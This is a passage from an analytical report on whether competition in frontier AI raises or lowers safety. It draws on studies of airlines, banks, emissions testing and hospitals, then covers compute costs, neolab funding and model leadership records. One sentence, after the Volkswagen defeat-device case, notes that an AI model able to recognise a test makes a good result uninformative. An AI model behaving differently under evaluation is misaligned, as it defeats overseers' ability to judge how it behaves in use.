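Henderson's incumbents tried to innovate and did badly, while Igami's could have moved more cheaply than entrants but preferred to wait. From outside, both look like established firms that arrive late, but they might respond very differently to a challenger. A firm that was protecting its profits can speed up once a rival starts to take them, whereas a firm with the wrong habits can spend more and still fall behind. The second firm may then be tempted to save time by shortening safety testing.

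Managers' beliefs can also hold a firm back. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how Polaroid, which made instant cameras, responded to digital photography. Its engineers had a good prototype of a digital camera by 1992, but the company did not sell one until 1996. Senior managers believed that a camera company makes its money from film, and they did not know how to profit from a camera that used none.

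Kodak probably doesn't fit this pattern, though it is often cited as an example. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) draws on organisational charts, executives' speeches, technical reports, the employee newspaper and financial filings from the half-century before the company's bankruptcy, and finds limited evidence of inertia. Kodak funded digital research for decades, sold several digital products and bought firms with promising technology. From the 1980s it also ran separate business units for digital work, as Christensen recommends for an incumbent facing disruption, but it still went bankrupt.

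So a leader's fall is poor evidence that it was complacent. Famous failures also attract more case studies than companies that survived a technological change uneventfully, so readers who know only the failures will overestimate how often entrants win.

### How often disruption really happened

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this suspicion in *How Useful is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They surveyed and interviewed 79 industry experts about 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as disruptive innovation, asking whether each case had the theory's four elements. The table combines counts from a 2015 Digitopoly blog post on the results, *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, with the researchers' later summary in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*.

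| Element of the theory | Cases in which the experts thought it held |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 of 77 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the threat | Just over 60% |
| Entrants displaced the incumbents | Just over 60% |
| All four | 7 of 77 (9%) |

The 9% is less damning than it sounds, because most of the cases failed on one element, whether customers were getting more than they needed. The experts found that only 17 cases met that condition, and seven of those passed the whole test. Airlines and surgery were among the cases that didn't meet it, because neither ever gave people more than they wanted.

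The last element, whether entrants displace incumbents, matters more for the question of who leads. In almost 40% of the cases, no disruptive entrant displaced the incumbents. Advocates of the theory had picked these cases, so a less selective sample would probably contain fewer victories for entrants. The experts also thought that almost 40% of incumbents had lacked the ability to respond, which is a different problem from listening too closely to their customers. Postal services, for instance, could do little about email.

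The survey has its own weaknesses. It drew on 79 experts for 77 cases, so most verdicts probably rest on one person's judgement, given long after the event. According to Digitopoly, King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. MIT Sloan Management Review published several responses in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, which Ivey Publishing (2016) summarises. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, of IE Business School, and Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, disputed the survey's conclusions. Ezra Zuckerman, of MIT, asked whether both sides were stressing the wrong parts of the theory.

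Christensen's complaint about loose use of his theory is a weak objection to King and Baatartogtokh's survey, because the survey used his own cases. They still recommended using the best parts of the theory alongside ordinary strategic analysis.

In frontier AI, a forecaster could watch whether the best models start to exceed what demanding customers need. If those customers stop paying extra for a more capable model, a cheaper entrant has a chance to compete.

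### Financial strain and caution

A challenger can affect safety without changing anyone's attitude to it, simply by taking the profits that would have paid for it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for such a link among 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. An accident in her data is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. She modelled the expected number for each airline in each year as

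expected accidents = departures × e^(Xβ),

where X contains the airline's characteristics, including its operating margin in the previous year, and β measures their effects. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and taxes. Using the previous year's margin keeps the cost of an accident from lowering the very profit that is supposed to explain it.

In Rose's basic estimate, a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with its own long-run average. This comparison matters because good managers might produce both profits and safety, which would link the two even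 if money had no effect. Her result suggests that the same airline had more accidents after its less profitable years.

The link was strongest among the smaller carriers, where Rose's estimates imply 14% to 19% fewer accidents for the same rise in margin. She found no clear effect for the six largest airlines. Accidents are too rare to establish that the two groups differ, so she also examined *incidents*, which are hazards that end without serious harm. Between 1981 and 1986, a rise of one percentage point in a small carrier's margin was associated with a 4% to 8% fall in reported incidents. At large carriers, reported incidents rose with profits. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report more of what goes wrong. But if struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, the true link at small carriers would be stronger than Rose measured.

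Rose offers two explanations for the large airlines' steadiness. They may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or federal inspectors may watch them more closely. She did not observe safety spending, so she could not tell which was right. Her small and large carriers are imperfect analogues for neolabs and frontier incumbents, because the small carriers had paying passengers, while many neolabs have no product and depend on investors' money. A neolab with a full bank account may be under less financial strain than an incumbent whose revenue has to cover enormous compute bills.

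Competition is also distinct from low profits. The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978, and new carriers entered, but Rose found no rise in accident risk in the data afterwards. Strong competition may therefore do little harm to safety where profits hold up or inspectors keep up their standards.

A later study by Peter Madsen suggests that the relation between profitability and safety is not linear. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, he examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Accidents were thus most likely near the target, where a small saving might decide whether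 managers reached it. In the racing models, too, firms are often more tempted to cut corners on safety in a close contest than in a lopsided one, so the most worrying AI developer may be one that is a few weeks from the lead.

A profitable firm also has more to lose by failing, which gives it another reason to be careful. In banking, the future profits that a bank would forfeit by failing are called its *charter value*. Suppose a bank with a charter worth V can either make safe loans that earn 1 or take a gamble that earns 3 half the time and otherwise ruins the bank. A public insurer repays the depositors after a failure, so the owners lose only the charter. Safe lending is worth 1 + V to the owners and the gamble is worth 0.5(3 + V), so they prefer safe lending if V is more than 1. If new competitors cut the charter's value from 2 to 0.5, the owners will gamble, because the gamble is then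 worth 1.75 and safe lending is worth 1.5.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this reasoning to explain why serious trouble in American banking began only in the early 1980s, half a century after deposit insurance was introduced. He hypothesized that growing competition had eroded charter values and that banks had responded by taking on riskier assets and holding less capital. In his sample of 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986, described in his 1988 working paper, banks with more valuable charters held more capital and could borrow uninsured money more cheaply, which suggests that lenders considered them safer.

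Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the research that followed and called the evidence "mixed". They also described how concentration can instead make a bank's loans more dangerous, even if the bank itself is cautious. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and a borrower who owes more interest has to take bigger risks to repay it. In later work, Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no evidence of a trade-off between competition and stability. The dispute is about whether the bank chooses the risk, as in Keeley's account, or largely the borrower, as in Boyd and De Nicolò's.

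A frontier AI company with a large expected income has something like a charter value. By Keeley's logic, it should be more careful than an entrant and become less careful as entrants catch up. This holds only if the company would lose that income after a disaster and its managers believe it would. The logic also fails if the largest profits go to whichever company leads, because holding back then puts the charter value at risk too.

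### When customers reward leniency, and when they reward care

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses this market to test whether competition encourages cheating, analysing 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

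The study counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. One additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, about 7,000 in every 100,000 normally fail, and one more rival would let through 70 of them, or one in a hundred. The estimate rises to 0.09 points after adjusting for the neighbourhood and for a car's make, model, age and mileage.

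Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of utilities and city governments, to check whether stations in busy areas simply see cleaner cars or learn tricks from one another. These stations have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Competition also had its greatest effect on the cars whose results are easiest to falsify. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, and the rules left more room for this with cars built in 2000 or earlier than with newer ones. Competition had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom change garages.

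Emissions testing stations have a clear financial motive to pass cars, since their customers are the drivers and not the people who breathe the exhaust. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars in repairs.

Emissions-testing stations in their first year of testing were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by testing leniently. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants led the race to the bottom rather than following incumbents. An entrant has few loyal customers and, because fees are fixed, cannot attract new ones with an introductory discount. Their study provides the most direct evidence from these industries that newcomers behave worse, but it covers a business that is cheap to enter and where one more polluting car is hard to notice. A new AI developer needs far more money,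 which its investors would lose in a scandal.

Car manufacturers have also cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared carmakers using emissions data more reliable than laboratory tests. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was stronger. When a car or an AI model can recognise a test, inspectors can learn little from a good result about how it behaves in use.

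English hospitals are the main example of a service that competition seems to have made safer. As NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains, local health authorities used to bargain with hospitals over price and volume. Reforms in the 2000s replaced this bargaining with fixed prices per treatment and gave every patient a choice of five hospitals. A hospital could then gain patients only by being better or more convenient.

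Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, examined records from 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. Where geography made competition more feasible, patients were less likely to die and went home sooner, at the same cost. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2010), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, compared how mortality from heart attacks changed after 2006 in more and less competitive areas. In a hypothetical case where deaths fell from 12 to 10 per hundred patients in more competitive areas and from 12 to 11 in less competitive ones, the estimated effect of competition would be one life saved per hundred patients. The 2011 journal version reports that mortality fell for patients in the more competitive areas.

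Heart-attack patients don't usually choose their hospital, because the ambulance crew decides where to take them. The researchers used these patients' survival as a sign of a hospital's general quality. That assumption may be reasonable, but it makes the link between competition and deaths less direct. A commentary from the Health Foundation, a British charity, calls the assumptions behind such studies "heroic but dubious", among them that routine records identify heart attacks reliably and that statistical adjustment removes differences in how ill patients were. Its author thought that competition might have had a marginal benefit at best. Hospitals with many rivals also started with higher heart-attack mortality than others, and that gap was already shrinking before patients gained their new choice in 2006. Part of the improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with the reform.

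### The conditions that separate the cases

Competition seems to have improved patient survival in England's hospitals but made New York's garages more willing to pass polluting cars in emissions tests, although prices were fixed in both. Fixed prices push firms to compete on quality as customers judge it, which means survival for a patient and a passing result for the driver of a polluting car.

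| Case | Can buyers judge safety? | Who bears the harm? | Prices | Outside inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American airlines | Poorly | Passengers and crew; the airline too | Controlled until 1978, then free | Federal inspectors | Lower profits went with more accidents at smaller carriers |
| New York emissions tests | They can judge leniency, and want it | The public | Fixed | State audits | More rivals went with more leniency |
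| American banks | Insured depositors have little need to | Owners, and the deposit insurer | Increasingly free | Bank supervisors | Disputed |
| English hospitals | Partly | Patients | Fixed | Public regulators | Lower mortality where competition was stronger, though critics doubt the size of the effect |
| Frontier AI | Everyday errors, yes; rare disasters, hardly | Users or the public, depending on the harm | Mostly free | Largely voluntary | Unsettled |

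Competition should raise safety when the buyer is the person at risk and can recognise a safer product. Fixed prices then help, because firms have fewer other ways to win customers. When the buyer benefits from a lapse and someone else is harmed, competition should lower safety, and fixed prices make the problem worse. In either case, thin profits add to the danger if safety is easy to cut, and a competent inspector reduces the danger. Four industries are too few to prove this rule, and some of the evidence for it is disputed, but it accounts for the main differences between them.

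Frontier AI meets the favourable conditions for only some harms. Someone who relies on a model for medical or legal advice is in much the same position as a patient, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack is more like the driver of the dirty car. Many harmless customers also prefer a model that refuses less, so a developer that loosens its safeguards can gain their business while the added risk falls on third parties.

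It is less clear whether buyers can see safety. Airlines are a discouraging precedent, because safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly, according to Savage, an economist at Northwestern University. AI customers also have less evidence than airline passengers, who can draw on decades of accidents that officials have investigated and published. However, large business customers might demand evidence that individuals cannot, and regulators might reward a good reputation, as Azoulay and colleagues argue.

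AI developers mostly set their own prices, so they can compete with a challenger by offering discounts as well as better models. Discounts reduce profit margins, and lower margins may have made the smaller airlines in Rose's study less safe. Free chatbots are closer to the fixed-price cases, because a developer cannot undercut a price of zero and has to compete for those users on speed, ability or willingness to answer.

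Inspection is the condition on which governments have the most influence, and the New York evidence shows how it can fail. The state conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended 109 others. Stations with more rivals still passed more cars. The stations were paid by the people whose cars they inspected. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar finding from finance, where bond issuers paid for their ratings and the arrival of a third rating agency led to higher and less accurate ratings. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for outside audits of AI companies. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the stations did, because they could lose customers to more lenient rivals.

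## What it costs to reach the frontier

How much money a new AI developer needs depends on whether it wants to match an existing model or build one more capable than any that exists. Matching a given model gets cheaper every year, while surpassing the best models gets more expensive. Much of the disagreement about whether entrants can still compete comes from confusing these two goals.

### The parts of the bill

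The cost of the final training run depends on how many arithmetic operations it takes. The largest known run in a summary by Epoch AI trained SpaceXAI's Grok 4 (2025) and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Epoch uses as its standard unit, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at best. If training reaches 40% of that speed and a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million. With 100,000 chips, it would last nearly five months. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, although the cost has grown more slowly because chips have improved.

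Developers spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, many of which presumably failed, and finds the same pattern at other laboratories. A neolab can avoid some of this expense if its founders remember which experiments failed at their old employer.

Developers also need chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion, so customers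 paid for all of this compute. An entrant without a product has to raise the same money from investors.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW) of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Building and equipping 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion at Epoch's price, but OpenAI avoided that outlay by renting. The table gives Epoch's estimates of the chips that five developers used in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

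| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. These figures are also a year old, and OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

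Staff cost much less than compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). Its operating expenses for the third quarter were $17.5 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Nearly $10 billion of that went to compute and infrastructure, and $2 billion was a charge for matching employees' donations, which left about $5.5 billion for salaries, marketing, partners' fees and everything else.

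AI now does some of the work that staff used to do, which adds to the compute bill. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. An entrant can buy these agents too, but only the versions its rivals choose to sell.

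### One neolab and one leader

A first funding round the size of Discovery Loop's, $1.2 billion, could once have paid for a serious attempt at the frontier. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and at that rate $1.2 billion would have lasted almost three years. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so the same amount would last about 11 days.

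The comparison is a little unfair to Discovery Loop, which does not have to serve Anthropic's customers. If Anthropic still uses two-thirds of its compute for training, research and its own work, that compute costs about $26 billion a year, and $1.2 billion would cover about 17 days of it.

If Discovery Loop instead spent the whole sum on a data centre, it would get about 32 megawatts at Epoch's price. With the same ratio of chips to power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the data centre would hold the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s, or one-sixtieth of OpenAI's fleet at the time. The number might be higher because newer chips do more work per watt, but Discovery Loop would have no money left to pay staff to use them.

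Neolabs can raise more money, but Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing at that rate, a neolab will need $4.8 billion next year to cover the same 11 days of it.

### Matching today's frontier and reaching the next one

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the high cost of training frontier models does little to protect the leaders from competition. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. They say this is because capability follows a power law in compute, so the last small improvement takes a disproportionate share of the total compute, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

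To see how quickly the two costs separate, suppose today's leading training run uses 1 unit of compute. Suppose also that the leaders keep multiplying that amount by five each year, as they have since 2020, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by two-thirds each year. The second rate is an assumption.

| Years from now | Compute to match today's best model | Compute for the leading run of that year | Ratio |
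|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 25 | 225 |

On these assumptions, a developer content to stay six months behind needs only about a quarter of the compute of the leading run, and one that waits a year needs about 7%. But a developer that wants to lead in two years needs 25 times as much compute as today's leader used, and must also pay for its experiments.

Goldstein and Salib accept that having the best model, even briefly, requires huge fixed costs. They argue persuasively that customers will have a choice of good models at low prices, but their argument gives little reason to expect an entrant to be the first to reach a new level of capability.

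DeepSeek reportedly trained its hit model for $294,000, but that sum covers only the last stage of training. It excludes the cost of the base model, which DeepSeek had already paid for, as well as experiments, staff and chip purchases. An entrant that budgeted on that basis would quickly run out of money.

### The case that compute decides the matter

The best argument for the incumbents holds even if a neolab has the better idea. Suppose a neolab invents an algorithm that gets ten times as much out of each chip. Once the leaders learn how it works, they can use it too, on a fleet perhaps 60 times as large, so the invention improves their next model more than the neolab's.

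To keep its advantage, the neolab would have to buy chips faster than the leaders could copy its algorithm. Even a company with powerful backers cannot get chips quickly. Anthropic announced a $50 billion build-out in November 2025, and its lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion for the chips by the summer of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A capable team could probably reimplement a published method in much less time.

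Recent history supports this argument. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek soon had a similar model, and the other large developers also changed their training to use the method. These were followers copying a leader, but a leader could copy a follower just as easily and would have more chips to run the resulting model.

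The argument is weaker on who takes the lead first. A developer with 60 times as many chips doesn't use them all for one training run. Suppose the leader devotes 5% of its chips to its biggest run, because it uses the rest to serve customers and run experiments, while the neolab devotes 60%. The leader's run then has 60 × 0.05/0.60 = 5 times as much compute as the neolab's. An algorithm more than five times as efficient would put the neolab ahead until someone copied it.

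These shares are invented. A neolab that used 60% of its chips for one run would be badly hurt if the run failed. But a developer that opens a tier counts as leading it, even if it loses its place three months later. A brief lead might also bring in the customers and investors that a neolab needs to buy more compute.

To copy a neolab's new method, the leaders must first find out what it is, which the neolab can delay by selling access to its model without publishing how it works. They must also take chips away from something else. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so scaling up a rival's idea would mean serving fewer customers or dropping some of its own research. These obstacles might give an entrant some months, but probably not enough time to build a comparable fleet of chips. The copying argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an entrant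 could keep a lead.

### Renting compute and borrowing from suppliers

A neolab hoping to reach the frontier on rented chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, would be renting in a much tighter market. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts this short-term capacity at $5 billion. A neolab that cannot commit to multi-year contracts would have to pay similar or higher prices.

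A shortage of compute explains part of the price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an estimate by two Epoch AI researchers that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment of nearly $700 billion by the largest cloud companies.

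Leading developers have also reserved much of the computing capacity that suppliers have yet to build. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. It expects this long-term capacity to replace its expensive short-term rentals. That would widen its cost advantage over small developers that rent compute.

However, Epoch AI thinks most AI compute is probably outside the frontier developers, and its *Data Insights* reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months. A sudden fall in demand could also put reserved chips back on the market. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). If sales disappoint, it can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice from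 early 2027. Most of its other large contracts don't allow this, but it might try to sublet the capacity. For now, a neolab can do research on rented chips, but renting is a poor way to get a frontier-sized fleet.

A supplier could solve the problem by helping to pay for the chips. In Anthropic's build-out, for example, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the chipmaker that supplies the TPUs, covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

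Investors charge 5.75% interest on the largest block of debt that Broadcom supports, worth $24 billion, and 8.5% on the part it doesn't support. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. This overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the supported lenders are also repaid first. Google provides similar support for five data centres, whose builders have borrowed about $15.2 billion. Suppliers and lenders were willing to back Anthropic far beyond its income, as its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced these plans.

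Epoch concludes from this that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. But supplier finance currently mostly strengthens incumbents such as Anthropic, because lenders rely on a customer's promise to pay rent for years, and a neolab without revenue cannot make that promise convincingly. Broadcom and its financial partners describe the deal as the first of many, with more than 20 GW planned by 2028 for frontier laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

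That could change if one supplier wanted another large customer. Alphabet has already taken part in Discovery Loop's funding, although $1.2 billion is tiny compared with these leases. But the largest cloud companies have less spare cash than they used to. Epoch projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A supplier with limited cash may prefer to support a customer that already has buyers for its models.

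### Cheaper capability, distillation and slower returns

The falling cost of a given capability greatly helps developers that only want to match the frontier. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) estimates that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Epoch estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

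But leaders get the same savings and can spend them on a more capable model. Falling prices also reduce what an entrant can charge while it tries to recover its costs. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. A neolab with one good model and no loyal customers would struggle to absorb such a loss.

*Distillation* lets a developer train its model partly on the outputs of someone else's, which saves it some of the research that the other developer paid for. It is difficult to judge how much this helps entrants now. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic earns money from such use and has been working to limit it, but that the company's amended filing gave no further detail on the effect on revenue. Distillation should be more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because a model trained on another's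 outputs mostly learns what that other model can already do. The owner of the better model can also try to cut off access.

If the returns to scale slowed, the leaders' larger fleets would be less valuable, but there is little evidence of a slowdown. In *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), the Brussels think tank Bruegel reported no sign of diminishing returns. Developers' spending since then suggests that they still expect scaling to be worthwhile, but they could be wrong.

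A slowdown in the gains from added compute would help entrants. If five times as much compute produced only a small improvement, leaders would find it harder to pull far ahead by spending more, and followers could stay close more easily. A new method would then be worth more than a bigger budget, which would help an entrant with an unusual approach. The leaders could still copy the method once they understood it.

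### What competition researchers conclude

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Suppose training a model costs 10 and serving each million users costs 1. One firm can serve four million users for 14, but two firms that split those users would spend a total of 24, because each has to train its own model.

In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk set out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to the way developers make pre-trained models, and applied them to the market of the time. Goldstein and Salib cite the study among analyses that warn of market power, but object that all of them came before reasoning models and DeepSeek's breakthrough.

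Their objection matters for RAND's study because the study concerns pre-trained models, whereas developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning. According to Goldstein and Salib, reinforcement learning depends on well-designed virtual environments in which a model can practise, and much less on data from a large user base. An entrant can build such environments without users, which lowers one barrier to entry, but it still has to pay for engineers and a lot of compute, which is the most expensive barrier.

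Bruegel considers the fixed cost of training the main barrier to entry. Start-ups therefore have to cooperate with large technology companies to get computing power and customers, even as their models compete with those companies' own. Bruegel doubts that regulators can do much about this, since banning such agreements would deprive start-ups of the infrastructure they need, and public budgets are too small to replace it. Bruegel expects that even the largest companies may have to collaborate if training costs keep growing exponentially.

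In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) argues that the AI market seems likely to become less competitive. Large technology companies control computing infrastructure, data, models and distribution, and can use them to decide which start-ups succeed. He wants governments to increase competition among compute providers and keep distribution open. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, because some market power gives firms a reason to innovate.

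The OECD finds that the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. Over three years, the number on what it calls the *AI Economic Frontier* rose from 2 to 8, and models stayed there for only a few months. But the OECD also finds that barriers such as concentrated compute, first-mover advantages and vertical integration (one company owning several stages of production) are persistent and likely to grow.

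These findings conflict less than they appear to. A model is on the OECD's economic frontier if no other model performs better at the same or a lower price, so a cheap model of middling ability can qualify. The rise from 2 to 8 developers on that frontier is good evidence that newcomers can sell competitive models. The concentration of compute matters more for judging whether eight developers could build the next, more capable tier of models, and the rise is weak evidence that they could.

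Corrigan treats Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as the incumbents, but high costs also protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips from some of those firms. The owners of compute could therefore help a new challenger overtake OpenAI and Anthropic. They have more reason to do so if they want another customer than if they already own shares in the leading developer.

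## Who has reached the frontier, and who is forecast to

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table lists each company's periods in the lead, counted in days from one record-setting release to the next. All scores are from the version of the index that Epoch AI was using in September 2026.

| Leader | From | Record-setting models and scores | Days in the lead |
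|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6), GPT-4o (128.8) | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini (136.6), o1 (142.7) | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 (147.1), o3-pro (147.5), GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 216 |
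| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 84 by 1 September 2026 |

OpenAI led for 80% of this period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from early 2024 to mid-2026 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Those figures count models, which makes the lead look much more contested than it was. The table also has 17 changes of model, but only nine changes of company, and the median completed stay for a company was 12 weeks. For example, the lead stayed with the same company when GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex.

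Some changes of leader are too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but it was 0.3 points behind in the edition of the scores used for Epoch's July 2026 analysis of GPT-4's long lead. In that edition, Anthropic does not have its latest period in the lead.

Eight of the 17 new records raised the top score by at least two points, a gain clear enough to count as a new tier. OpenAI set seven of these, and Google set the other with Gemini 3 Pro. The two-point cutoff is arbitrary, and it excludes small gains that add up. By the time Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the record, the top score had risen almost four points above GPT-4's without any single step larger than 1.2 points.

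OpenAI and Anthropic kept the lead through the autumn. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, though Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. By late October, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5.1 had gained two points between editions, so Astra's earlier 166 and Argon's later 166 do not show that the two models were level. Epoch also changed the index's statistical method, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, which may explain part of the shift. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

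### The last entrant to take the lead

Anthropic is the clearest example of an entrant that reached the frontier. Its Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, almost seven points below GPT-4. Less than eight months later, Claude 3 Opus at least matched GPT-4.

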